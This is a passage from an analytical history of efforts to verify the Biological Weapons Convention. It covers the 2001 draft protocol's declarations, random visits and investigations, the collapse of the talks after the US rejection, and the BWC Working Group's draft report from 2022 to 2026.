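- every laboratory with the highest level of containment;
- laboratories with the next level of containment, if they were larger than 100 square metres and made vaccines or did certain other work, such as genetically modifying a listed agent;
- containment facilities for plant diseases, above the same size;
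- other sites that produced listed agents, engineered them or turned them into aerosols, in ways the draft specified;
- certain factories that made vaccines, other microorganisms or biological pest controls.

The protocol's list of agents would have determined only which sites governments had to declare. The convention's general purpose criterion would still have applied, so holding an unlisted agent for use as a weapon would have remained illegal.

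The size limits were meant to keep the work manageable, and several European governments expected to declare only tens of sites each. But the limits also left gaps. Barbara Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, supported the protocol but complained in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol* that many biodefence facilities would escape declaration and that drug factories, apart from vaccine plants, would report almost nothing. She blamed American demands for these gaps. The small germ factory that the Pentagon built in Nevada might have been exempt as a facility, although the project should still have appeared in the summary of the biodefence programme.

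Governments that missed the deadline for their yearly declarations would have faced penalties, which the CBM system has never had. A government whose declaration was six months late would have lost access to everyone else's. According to Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, it could also have lost its vote or its right to sit on the organisation's council. Losing access would have mattered little to a government that never read the declarations, so the threat to its vote was probably the more useful penalty.

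Suppose the measles vaccine company's factory in the imaginary country meets the criteria. Under the CBM system, the official in the foreign ministry could leave the factory out if the company was slow to reply. The protocol would have legally bound the government to declare it, so the government would have needed some way of making the company supply the details.

### How visits would work

The new organisation could make up to 120 visits a year worldwide. In a full year, between 60 and 90 of them would be "randomly selected transparency visits" to declared sites. The rest would either help governments that asked for assistance or clear up questions about a declaration.

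The more sites a country declared, the likelier it would be to receive a random visit. But no country would receive more than seven visits in a year, and every country that declared sites would receive at least two in five years. No site would receive more than three in five years. These limits would spread visits very unevenly across sites. In a country with 100 eligible sites, an average site would be visited no more than about once in 14 years. If the imaginary country had three eligible sites, its vaccine factory could expect a visit every seven or eight years, or sooner.

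When the factory's turn came, the government would have 14 days' notice. A team of at most four people would arrive, normally bringing only instant cameras, voice recorders, computers and protective equipment. Only the hosts could operate the cameras, and they would receive copies of all the information the team collected. The visitors would compare the factory with its declaration, but they could not take samples. They might ask to see the production area, talk to staff and look at records, but the host government would decide how much access to give inside the site.

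A manager who was hiding something would have had two weeks to prepare for a visit, but that might not have been enough. The Soviet hosts in 1991 had much longer and still failed to hide everything, although their visitors came in larger teams and had a defector's account to guide them. A random visit would more often have found a careless declaration than a weapons programme, but it would also have made a cover story harder to maintain.

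In a joint paper, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and PhRMA, which represents the American drug industry, disagreed about visits that did not follow an accusation. FAS thought these visits were essential, but PhRMA thought they put confidential information and a company's reputation at too much risk. Both accepted "managed access", in which the host may cover equipment or restrict where the visiting team goes and for how long.

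### What the trial inspections found

Governments had some practical evidence on whether inspections would expose commercial secrets. During the experts' study, the Netherlands and Canada carried out a joint trial inspection at a large vaccine facility, and Britain held a practice inspection at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three countries told the other experts that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. Similarly, Evans Medical later opened its Liverpool site to a Russian visit without apparent harm.

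The trials don't show that inspectors would detect cheating. The result the countries reported was about confidentiality, and presumably neither plant had anything illegal to hide. Two sites chosen by willing governments also can't represent a whole industry. VEREX recorded that protecting company secrets needed more work before members could agree.

The September 2001 editorial called for many more trials at industrial and biodefence sites. Countries from different regions would test declarations and visits together, and later full investigations. The editorial argued that governments needed shared experience to judge which procedures were useful and acceptable. It would have been better to gain that experience before the final months of negotiation.

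### How questions about a declaration were to be settled

Suppose the organisation's staff read the company's annual report and find a new production building that the government's declaration does not mention. The organisation's director-general could write to the government for an explanation and then ask for a meeting. Another member country could also raise the question, directly or through the organisation. The government could invite a team to visit the building at any point.

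If the letters and the meeting did not settle the matter, the director-general could suggest that the government offer a visit. The government would have 21 days to do so. After that, the organisation's Executive Council could vote to send a team anyway, with seven days' notice. The host would keep the same control over access as in a random visit.

The director-general had less power over undeclared sites and could only ask the government responsible to submit a declaration. Another member could pursue the matter, and the Council could eventually order a visit.

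The early steps of this procedure would have given governments a polite way to ask about a report, something the CBM system lacks. Those steps would probably have resolved most questions, since a building is more often left out of a report by mistake than to hide a violation.

### How an investigation would start and run

A government with a more serious suspicion could ask for an investigation, either of a particular facility or, in a field investigation, of an area where somebody might have used a weapon or where a disease outbreak looked suspicious. The request would have to include details such as the approximate time and place of the suspected activity, and press reports alone would not count as evidence about an outbreak.

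The director-general would check the request and pass it to the Executive Council, which had 51 members. The votes needed depended on the case:

| Subject of the request | Rule for members present and voting |
|---|---|
| Suspected use of a weapon on the requesting country's territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Suspected use on another country's territory | Goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it |
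| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting country's territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on another country's territory | Goes ahead only if a majority approves |
| A suspect facility | Goes ahead only if a majority approves |

No country would have had a veto. Cuba's 1997 complaint would have come under the rule that was easiest to meet, because Cuba was asking for an investigation on its own territory. Another country's request to investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak would have needed a majority, which the Soviet Union and its allies might have blocked.

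Suppose a neighbouring country accuses the vaccine factory of growing a weapons agent, and a majority of the Council members who vote approve a facility investigation. The government would get at least 12 hours' notice before the team landed, and would have to give the team access within 108 hours (four and a half days) of that notice. Up to 25 investigators could then work at the site for 84 hours, starting with the least intrusive methods.

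The host would still have the final say over access. It could cover sensitive equipment, close parts of buildings unrelated to the accusation and refuse to let the team take samples. In return, it would have to make "every reasonable and feasible effort" to show its compliance in some other way. The factory might refuse to hand over its vaccine strain, for example, but offer production records or run a test while the investigators watched. If it offered nothing, the investigators could report that too.

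The delay was a serious weakness. Tucker's *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention* had recommended no more than 24 hours' notice, because a biological site is easier to clean than a chemical one and traces disappear. An outbreak investigation would depend less on reaching a single building quickly. A team of up to 30 people would get access to the area within 48 hours of arriving and could stay for 30 days.

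The Council would then consider the team's report. If a country had broken the treaty, the full membership could suspend its rights or recommend joint action against it, and could take the case to the UN. The Council could also penalise a government for a malicious request, for instance by suspending its right to make another.

### The planned organisation

The Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons would have had about 250 staff in The Hague or Geneva. All the protocol's members would meet at a yearly conference to set policy and the budget. They would elect the Executive Council for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region, such as 11 for Africa and 12 for Western and associated countries. A technical secretariat under the director-general would collect declarations and carry out visits and investigations. It would also analyse the declarations, whereas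 nobody had been assigned to read the reports submitted under the confidence-building measures.

The organisation also had to attract governments that cared more about medicine and trade than about inspections. A committee of 57 countries would oversee a department that promoted cooperation in peaceful biology. Members could ask for help if somebody attacked or threatened them with biological weapons. They would review their own export controls and report sales of certain equipment, such as specialised fermenters.

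The protocol would have taken effect once 65 countries had ratified it, including a minimum number from each region. No particular country had to join, so no single government could have held up the rest. But a BWC member could also have stayed out and avoided the new duties, and a country with a secret programme would have had good reason to do so.

### Making concealment riskier

Rosenberg told a congressional committee in June 2001 that no system could give high confidence of detecting violations, and that the negotiators had never tried to build one. They wanted to make a violator more likely to be found out and to give innocent countries a credible way to answer a false accusation.

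The reasoning behind random visits came largely from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. If outsiders never visit, the best place to hide a weapons programme is inside a legitimate laboratory or factory, where the equipment and staff have an innocent explanation. Random visits make hiding it there riskier. A government could move the work to a secret site, but it would lose the innocent explanation. Failing to declare equipment there that it was required to declare would itself be a violation, and if a foreign intelligence agency noticed the site, other countries could demand an investigation.

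Tucker reached much the same conclusion, and the argument has some merit. Biopreparat hid weapons work behind civilian institutes, and regular visits would have made that more difficult. But the exemptions in Tóth's text weakened the argument. A site below the size limits could legally have stayed undeclared, so finding it would not have proved a violation. Some drug factories would have had to give only general information and would have received no random visits, at least until members reviewed the rules. The argument also assumes that somebody would have found a secret site, but the organisation would have had few means of finding one by itself. Neither Rosenberg nor Tucker quantified the added risk to a violator.

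Pearson and colleagues, who strongly favoured the protocol, compared judging compliance to doing a jigsaw. Inspectors don't need every piece, as long as the ones they have all belong to the same picture. A declaration, a visit and a company's published research might each reveal little, but a false account would have to be consistent with all of them.

### Why chemical weapons are easier to inspect

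Mahley recalled in 2010 that many Western negotiators had taken the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) as their model (Dando and Whitby, 2025). That treaty took effect in 1997. Its members declare weapons stocks and relevant industrial plants to an organisation in The Hague, which sends inspectors to watch the weapons being destroyed and to routinely inspect industry. A member can also request a challenge inspection at any site in another member country, declared or not.

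The protocol had the same basic structure as the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but its routine measures were lighter. Britain's CWC declaration for 1997 covered more than 550 plants at over 150 sites, perhaps ten times what it would have declared under the protocol. CWC inspectors can take samples on routine inspections and visit plants more often if they handle riskier chemicals, whereas the protocol's random visits allowed no samples and did not favour riskier sites. However, the protocol had penalties for late declarations and a detailed procedure for questions, which the CWC lacked.

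Tucker describes several reasons why chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones. A military stock of nerve agent weighs many tonnes, while a comparable stock of a biological agent may weigh only kilograms. Chemical weapons also need particular ingredients in proportion to the amount produced, so inspectors can compare what a plant buys with what it sells and ask about the difference. This comparison is of very little use for biological weapons, because microbes multiply from a tiny starting culture.

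Industry has almost no peaceful need for large amounts of nerve agent, but a vaccine maker may have to grow a dangerous microbe in bulk. Nerve agents leave distinctive residues that laboratories can identify reliably. Many microbes, however, occur naturally, so finding one does not prove that anyone produced it, and a test may miss a biological agent that the inspectors did not expect. Biotechnology companies also tend to have more valuable secrets to protect than chemical companies, such as an engineered strain that a rival could copy from a sample.

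The negotiators of the chemical treaty also knew their industry better. Governments had surveyed chemical production and trade, which helped the negotiators write workable rules. Mathews (2000) found that only a few BWC members had done the same for biotechnology, even though their CBM returns already held much of the information.

Even with these advantages, routine chemical inspections depend on funding. A quarterly review published alongside Rosenberg's article reports that in the first three months of 2001 the chemical organisation inspected 16 industrial sites but none in two of its categories of chemical plant, because it was short of funds. A biological organisation with 250 staff would have faced the same risk and might not have been able to afford the maximum of 120 visits.

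CWC members have never used their right to request a challenge inspection. A country that requests one may have to reveal intelligence and damage its relations with the accused country, and the inspectors may still find nothing. Pearson and colleagues expected investigations under the protocol to be extremely rare for similar political reasons. The threat of an investigation could still deter a violator, and governments may prefer to settle their doubts privately. But MacEachin's argument depends on the belief that some government would eventually request an investigation, and the absence of challenge inspections under the CWC could lead a government planning to cheat to doubt that.

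## Why the protocol talks collapsed in 2001

Tóth issued his draft of the protocol two months after George W. Bush became president. The new administration was reviewing American policy on the talks, and in April reports began to appear that it would reject the draft. It did reject it on 25 July 2001, and the other governments soon stopped negotiating.

The talks ended mostly for political reasons, before anyone had tried the protocol, so their collapse doesn't prove that a ban on biological weapons can't be verified. The United States came close to arguing that such a ban is impossible to verify, and some of its technical points were good.

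### The last session of the Ad Hoc Group

The group's final session before the November review conference opened in Geneva on 23 July, with four weeks to finish the protocol. In the first two days, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks said they wanted to finish it on the basis of Tóth's text, according to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), a point-by-point reply to the American case. Brazil spoke for 36 countries.

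On the third morning Mahley told the group that the United States was "unable to support the current text, even with changes" (State Department, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, reports that a senior official said that day that the policy review had found 37 problems with the draft. Mahley promised other ideas for strengthening the BWC but described them only in general terms. Most delegations had seen press reports that Washington would reject the text, but they had not expected it to reject the whole approach.

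The delegates spent most of the remaining time trying to write a report on their own work. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* recounts that the United States said it would block any version that blamed it for the failure or even mentioned "one delegation". Someone then proposed attaching every government's statements to the report. The Western Group, made up of the United States and its allies, objected that this would set a precedent. The delegates gave up in the early hours of 18 August, unable to agree on even a one-paragraph report.

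### Why the others did not finish without the United States

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so one objection could stop it from adopting the protocol. But the protocol's supporters could have bypassed the group by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Pearson and colleagues urged them to do this, since the protocol could take effect without the United States. Governments had taken the nuclear test ban treaty to the Assembly in 1996, after India blocked it in Geneva. Collecting the 65 ratifications the protocol needed would probably have taken at least four years, and supporters could have used that time to win over Washington.

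The other countries did not try to go on without the United States, partly because many did not want a protocol that excluded it. Japan called American participation imperative. Mexico said a meaningful result needed the support of every country in the talks, and Iran said it needed the support of every country with advanced biotechnology. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so a system without it would have had a very large gap and lost a major source of money. Earlier drafts had capped any one country's share of the budget at 25 per cent, a limit meant mainly for the United States.

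The protocol's supporters were also badly prepared. According to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, many delegations had no instructions for a complete American refusal and could not easily get new ones from their capitals in August. Neither the European Union nor the Western Group took the lead. The EU said it looked forward to the American alternatives, although some diplomats privately doubted that there were any (Rissanen 2001, *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*).

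### The December review conference

That autumn, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. On 1 November President Bush proposed that BWC members pass strict criminal laws against biological weapons, improve their oversight of dangerous microbes and write a code of ethics for scientists. He also asked for a UN procedure to investigate suspicious outbreaks, although the protocol his government had rejected in July contained such a procedure.

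John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the review conference on 19 November that the United States believed six countries had biological weapons programmes or were pursuing them: Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya, Syria and Sudan. A journalist asked him repeatedly whether the United States would take its accusations to a formal consultative meeting, as Cuba had in 1997, and got no answer.

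By late afternoon on 7 December, the day the conference was due to end, delegates had agreed on most of the final declaration. With less than two hours left, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate. Members would instead meet once a year, and any expert group they set up could write reports but not negotiate. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) reports that the Americans had not consulted even close allies, and that the proposal met with "shock and anger". Pearson, Dando and Sims were strong critics of American policy, but the outcome fits their account. The other members refused to end the mandate, and the conference adjourned for eleven months to avoid failing completely.

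The United States could already block anything the Ad Hoc Group did, so it had little immediate need to abolish the group. It probably wanted to make the talks harder to revive, perhaps under a later president. Ward noted in 2004 that the group and its mandate still legally existed, although the group had not met since August 2001.

### Whether the protocol would have caught cheats

Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a violator. Thousands of American facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant to the BWC, and the list was always changing. The declared sites would therefore be an almost random selection of the places a violator might use, and inspectors would visit only a random sample of those sites. Most visits would also take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, and those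 countries were the least likely to be cheating. Mahley said the United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

Pearson and colleagues answer the point about selection well. The negotiators had not picked sites at random but had tried to pick the most relevant ones. National surveys suggested that this would produce manageable lists:

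| Country | Sites it expected to declare |
|---|---|
| Canada | 30 to 50 |
| Italy | 40 |
| Five Nordic countries together | 50 |

The United States had itself asked for fewer biodefence and production sites on the list, and was now complaining that the list was incomplete.

The visits would also have been at least as frequent as some inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States supported. If countries had declared 2,500 sites worldwide, inspectors could have made random visits to 3.6 per cent of them each year. For 2000, the chemical weapons organisation planned to inspect 8 per cent of the plants in one category of industrial chemicals and 0.1 per cent of those in a much larger category.

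Pearson and colleagues thought a government that wanted to cheat would probably stay out of the protocol for fear of exposure. They meant this as evidence that the protocol would have been a deterrent, but it also supports Mahley's complaint that inspectors would mostly visit the innocent.

The best reply from the protocol's supporters is that Mahley compared it with an ideal system when he should have compared it with the BWC as it stood. Under the BWC alone, governments had patchy CBM returns and no right to enter any site. Australia made a similar argument, telling the negotiating group that the protocol could not provide absolute verification but would make cheating more difficult.

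A few hours after the speech, Mahley conceded to journalists that investigations of suspect sites, including undeclared ones, might have "at least some value" and were not one of his government's major difficulties with the draft (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Those investigations were the protocol's main way of dealing with secret sites. Mahley said they could not be effective within this particular protocol, but did not explain why.

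In November Bolton added that the protocol would give cheats a "stamp of approval" and everyone else a false sense of security. He could have been right if governments had treated an uneventful visit as proof of innocence. But a random visit could at most have shown that a site matched its declaration, and a sensible government would have kept using other means to watch countries it suspected.

Mahley insisted that none of this was new. He told the journalists that the United States had said since 1991 that the BWC was not verifiable, and had never regarded the draft as a "verification protocol". This is partly true. Ward confirms that the Clinton administration also doubted that anyone could verify the treaty, but says it thought more openness would still deter some violations. In 1998 the United States joined 28 other countries in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. In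 July 2000 it and the other G8 countries promised to work to conclude what they called the "Verification Protocol" as early as possible in 2001. The Bush administration had found no new technical problem, but had decided that an imperfect system's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

### Biodefence and trade secrets

Mahley argued that even a short visit could reveal a company's secrets. A factory's capacity might suggest how large a market its owner expected, and its equipment layout might show a rival how to work more efficiently. The protocol allowed the company to cover things, but visitors might still guess what was underneath. Covering too much could also look suspicious and encourage false accusations, which the company could refute only by revealing more.

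Pearson and colleagues list eleven practice visits that other governments had reported to the group between 1996 and 2000. Nine took place at industrial, vaccine or drug facilities and two at biodefence facilities. They conclude that the risk to secrets was minimal. This evidence is useful, but governments were reporting on their own trials, none of the visits was American, and a host can't be sure what a visitor has worked out.

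Mahley's earlier testimony is more damaging to the American case. In September 2000 he told a congressional subcommittee that inspections under the chemical treaty had not compromised sensitive information at military or commercial sites. He said the government was "confident" that it could protect biological sites equally well by the time a protocol was in place. Chemical inspections were considerably more intrusive than the protocol's random visits would have been.

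Pearson and colleagues also point out that the United States would have received at most seven random visits a year, while its Food and Drug Administration made about 22,000 inspections. The visits would therefore have been a small burden, but this comparison does not address secrecy, since a company may trust its own government's inspectors more than foreign ones. Still, the replies on trade secrets are convincing overall, because seven visits a year, with the host controlling access, were a small risk, and the American government had recently said it could manage a similar one.

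The replies on biodefence are weaker. Pearson and colleagues cite a clause in the draft that protected each country's right to develop defences, but protecting that right would not necessarily protect a country's secrets. They also wrote in August 2001 that the United States was already far more open about its biodefence programme than any other country. A few weeks later, the New York Times revealed the secret American projects that had never appeared in a CBM return.

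Mahley described a real dilemma. If the rules exempted enough sites to protect American secrets, a violator could use the same exemptions to hide a weapons programme, but if they covered everything, they would expose where the United States was vulnerable. Pearson and colleagues reply that the United States had created the problem by asking for the exemptions. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma.

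An editorial in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* suggests a partial solution, in which governments would routinely declare only the location and general nature of their defensive work.

### What the drug and biotechnology companies wanted

The State Department listed intellectual property problems for drug and biotechnology companies among its reasons for rejecting the protocol. When a journalist suggested that the companies' lobbying had decided the matter, Mahley called this "incorrect" and said the cost to companies was one part of a wider assessment by all the agencies involved. Officials would probably have said this even if lobbying had been decisive, but other evidence also suggests that industry did not decide the outcome alone.

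PhRMA, the drug industry's association, opposed routine visits but not every kind of inspection, and Mahley noted that the industry's published opinions did not rule out some international agreement. American negotiators had already won concessions that would have helped the companies, such as light reporting duties for most drug factories. Britain, Germany and Switzerland also had large drug companies with secrets to protect, but all three had carried out practice visits at industrial sites and still supported finishing the protocol.

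Companies therefore probably influenced the draft's contents more than its rejection. Their objections gave the administration a good argument at home, but a government that wanted the protocol could have pointed to the concessions.

### Export controls and the case that the talks would have failed anyway

The United States and its allies coordinate export controls on sensitive biological and chemical equipment through an informal body called the Australia Group. Several developing countries considered these controls unfair because the BWC also gives members a right to trade for peaceful purposes. Mahley complained that a delegation had demanded that same week that such arrangements be dissolved once the protocol took effect.

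Pearson and colleagues reply that Tóth's text contained no such demand. It required each member to review its laws on transfers and strengthen them where necessary. Their reading of the text is correct, but the countries making the demand also had to agree to the final version, and the United States could reasonably worry about what those countries would want in return.

Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, builds a broader explanation on this point. In 1994, governments could agree on a mandate for the talks only by including everyone's aims. Western countries wanted measures to promote compliance, while Russia insisted on "definitions of terms and objective criteria" and developing countries on measures to promote trade and scientific cooperation. Because the group worked by consensus, each side could block the whole protocol until it got what it wanted.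 Ward concludes that the talks could have ended only in deadlock or in a protocol that damaged the BWC.

Some of the proposals do look damaging. Russia wanted to set a threshold quantity for each agent and presume that any country holding less was complying with the treaty. That would have weakened the general purpose criterion, since a small stock can be grown into a large one. When Russia also asked for definitions of more than a dozen terms in the BWC, a Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant.

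An export plan written mainly by Iran, India, Pakistan and China would have required a government to approve a sale if the buyer's country promised to use the goods peacefully. If the government still refused, the buyer's country could appeal to a panel of experts, whose majority decision would be binding. To win, the seller's government would have to show that the buyer's country was breaking the BWC, which would probably mean revealing secret intelligence.

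Tóth left most of this out of the text, and several governments complained when they saw it in the spring. By the end of the session, about forty countries had shown support for the text, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. But on 4 May, China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for a return to the older draft with all its disputed passages (UN, *Joint statement on the process of the BTWC Ad Hoc Group Negotiations*, 2001).

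By July, several of the critics sounded much more willing to finish the talks. The positions below come from Ward and from *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*.

| Country | Spring 2001 | July 2001, before the American speech |
|---|---|---|
| China | Wanted to end "discriminatory" export controls and remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks | Firmly believed in a successful conclusion |
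| India | Wanted binding export guidelines in the protocol | Wanted "limited adjustments" to Tóth's text |
| Iran | Said there would be no protocol without a settlement on exports | Was ready to discuss Tóth's text and make trade-offs |
| Pakistan | Wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds | Favoured finishing before the review conference |
| Russia | Wanted to remove outbreak investigations and add definitions | Called for "resolute steps" to finish that year |

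This is weak evidence against Ward's view that failure was inevitable. The 50 or so countries had backed the text as a basis for finishing the talks, and many still wanted changes. Rissanen reports a suspicion that a few endorsed it only to "score cheap points" because they expected the United States to reject it. Australia, which supported the protocol, warned after the American speech that the talks depended on much more than the US position.

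In January 2002 Pearson and colleagues listed more than 50 like-minded countries that might work together to strengthen the treaty. The list included Japan, Brazil, South Africa and most of Europe, but not China, India, Iran, Pakistan or Russia. In 2001, any one of those five could still have blocked consensus in the Ad Hoc Group.

Ward is probably right that the group would not have adopted Tóth's text unchanged in August 2001. The claim that no acceptable deal was possible is much harder to support. Ward acknowledges that in the talks on chemical weapons and the nuclear test ban, China and some developing countries also attacked the chairman's text and won late concessions. The dissatisfaction may have been wider in 2001, as Ward says, but four weeks of bargaining would have shown how much of it was a negotiating tactic.

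The American decision to reject the protocol is also harder to explain if the talks were certain to deadlock. If the Bush administration had expected that, it could have waited and let Iran or Russia take the blame. It may not have cared about the blame, or it may have feared that the other countries would agree.

### Technical limits and political causes

The collapse of the talks is poor evidence about whether the protocol would have worked, because nobody had tested whether an inspection team could find a hidden weapons programme. Mahley told the group that even the most intrusive inspections would not be good enough, but he did not share the analysis behind that conclusion.

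Some of the technical objections would apply to any protocol, whoever was president. Ward notes that equipment in a single room could produce enough agent for a devastating attack, and that a legitimate factory could switch to producing agent within days. Occasional visits could not rule this out. The protocol's supporters mostly accepted that, but disagreed with the United States about whether a greater chance of exposing violators was worth having.

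The change of president from Clinton to Bush may have been decisive. Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, said the Clinton administration "probably would have come to the same conclusion". Whitehair and Brugger report that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons for Clinton's National Security Council, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Both had a side to defend, but the Clinton administration had publicly supported declarations, visits and investigations, which makes Harris's version somewhat more likely.

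The timing was unlucky for the protocol's supporters. Clinton had called in 1996 for governments to finish it by 1998. According to Ward, the American government was too divided between 1995 and 2000 to lead the talks, and Tóth's compromise came only after Clinton had left office. An earlier text might have won an American signature, but it would still have needed approval from the Senate, which attached 28 conditions to the Chemical Weapons Convention and rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

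The consensus rule made it easy for one government to stop the talks, and then to stop the group from reporting why. The review conference's rules, however, allowed a vote by two-thirds majority after a 48-hour delay, as Pearson and colleagues pointed out, and the protocol's supporters may have had enough votes to adopt a text. Even then, the United States, Russia and Iran could each have stayed out and kept inspectors away from their laboratories.

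## The working group on strengthening the convention since 2022

After the protocol talks collapsed in 2001, BWC members put verification aside for two decades. They took it up again in December 2022, when the ninth review conference created the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, open to every state party. According to CBW Events, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, said in August 2026 that its main achievement was breaking "a 21-year-old deadlock".

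By then the Working Group had provisionally agreed on most of a draft report. If members adopt it, the system of confidence-building measures should get more staff, more training and a regular review of its forms. The convention would still have no inspectors, but another group would discuss whether to have them.

### The 2022 mandate

The conference asked the Working Group to recommend "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists its seven topics:

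- cooperation and assistance in peaceful biology, under Article X;
- scientific and technological developments;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national laws and other measures to carry out the treaty;
- help for countries that suffer or fear a biological attack, under Article VII;
- the treaty's organisation, institutions and finances.

The word "possible" let governments take part without committing themselves, as it had in the 1994 mandate for the protocol talks. The conference left that mandate in force, so members could in theory revive the old negotiations.

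The conference gave the group 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. The group has to work by consensus, so it can't use the two-thirds vote that the review conference's rules allow. Its report will only make recommendations. The tenth review conference, due in 2027, or an earlier special conference would decide what to do with them, which gives a government that dislikes a measure a second chance to block it.

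### Two new bodies and the link between them

The 2022 conference also decided in principle to set up two permanent bodies, and left the Working Group to design them. One would advise members on science. Members now formally review scientific developments only at review conferences, and in between they rely largely on working papers and side events. In August 2026, for example, UNODA's programme included a briefing by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on what AI systems can and can't do in biology.

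Some governments wanted a small committee of scientists, while others wanted a body open to experts from every member. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that most came to accept a mixture of the two. The current design has a Review Group that reports every year, a Reporting Committee, and temporary working groups on particular subjects. Experts would act as individuals, not on their governments' instructions. They would have to declare conflicts of interest, but in August 2026 members had not agreed what should happen to an expert who failed to do so.

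The other body would promote cooperation and assistance. All members would belong to an Advisory Group, which would approve a programme of projects as a single package. A smaller Steering Group would draw up the programme and oversee the work. Voluntary contributions would pay for it. One proposal would let a government observe the Steering Group if it gives more than 10 per cent of the yearly target; for donors that are not states parties, the threshold would be 20 per cent. Members disagreed about whether this would give donors too much influence or whether donors would withhold money without it, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

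The link between the two bodies is political, since a panel of scientists could work without an assistance fund. Under Article X, countries that gave up biological weapons and accepted controls were promised access to peaceful biology in return. Many governments care more about this access than about verification, and the promise of a cooperation body was essential to consensus in 2022. Some delegations have since insisted that the two bodies get equal prominence, and in August 2026 members reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would match. As a result, a dispute over who may pay into the fund can delay scientific advice that hardly anyone opposes.

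### From a rolling text to a draft report

In December 2024 the group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, tried to get the two bodies adopted early by circulating a draft decision for a special conference in 2025. On the second-to-last evening of the session, Russia stopped the plan by announcing its own interpretation of the group's mandate. Thirty-nine countries, including the United States, later set out a different interpretation in a joint paper. The session closed without even a report on its proceedings, according to CBW Events (2024), as the Ad Hoc Group's last session had in 2001.

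Meyer then moved to a single text on all the topics. It began as a list of elements in May 2025 and became a "rolling text" in July and a draft final report in October. From December, the secretariat highlighted passages in green once members had agreed on them in a formal meeting. From early 2026, it also used yellow for passages they had agreed on only in informal talks.

| Date | Share of the text agreed |
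|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half (green) |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60% (green and yellow) |
| 13 February 2026 | 75% (green and yellow) |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6% (green) |
| 21 August 2026 | 93.5% (green and yellow) |

These percentages make the report look closer to adoption than it is. A sentence thanking the secretariat counts as much as an equally long one on verification, and members agreed on the easy passages first. The agreement is also provisional, so no government has to stand by any part of the report unless the group adopts all of it.

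On the first day of the August 2026 session, some delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal talks. Meyer asked what the point was of sending anyone to those talks, and told the diplomats, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody". Delegates also had to spend time on small matters, such as checking six languages to establish that "biannually", in a 2011 decision about reports on cooperation, meant every two years and not twice a year.

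From the third day, Meyer split the hardest issues among small groups that met at the same time. This worked better, although a one-person delegation could not follow them all.

### What the draft would change about the yearly reports

Members provisionally agreed on the whole section on CBMs in August 2026. In the October 2025 version, most of that section builds on the existing work of the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), which would run a full training programme, improve the online platform and set up a network of experts to help governments that ask. The draft also endorses the step-by-step approach to filing as an interim measure.

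The most useful change may be that assessed contributions would pay for part of the training, as Feakes had suggested, making it less dependent on voluntary ones. The draft would also increase the ISU's staff from four posts to seven. One of the current four expires in 2027.

Members would review the forms at the 2027 conference and then once in every five-year cycle. They last made a large change to the forms in 1991, so a regular review is overdue. A review would not guarantee changes, though, since members would presumably still have to agree on each one by consensus.

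The draft's proposals for analysing the returns are much more cautious. The ISU would "compile and make available" factual information about them, which members could use to identify trends. It might, for example, publish the number of governments that reported a high-containment laboratory. It would not be asked to judge whether a return was accurate or complete, and the section does not provide for members to discuss one another's returns. Many of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed wanted much more than this. But Iran had objected to the ISU using any outside information, and some governments might have been less willing to file if the ISU seemed to be grading them.

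Proposals for new forms delayed the section until the last afternoon of the August session. Russia wanted the review to consider proposals that governments had already made, including its own for a form on military biological laboratories abroad. That form would burden the United States most, because of its work with laboratories like those in Ukraine. Other governments promoted voluntary transparency measures, such as opening a laboratory to foreign visitors. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how some delegations had argued in February that the report should list past proposals of both kinds or of neither.

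Peru drafted a compromise between the two positions. Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study it. With the compromise, Russia's form will probably be considered at the review, but the United States could still block its adoption.

### What the draft offers on verification

On verification, members would create another open-ended working group, meaning one that any state party can join. In the October 2025 draft, its job would be to develop measures for "detecting and deterring non-compliance", again including possible legally binding ones. It would consider:

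- checks at sites and from a distance;
- compulsory declarations, and how they would fit with the CBMs;
- investigations of suspected violations;
- whether the treaty needs its own organisation;
- how to train enough experts in every region.

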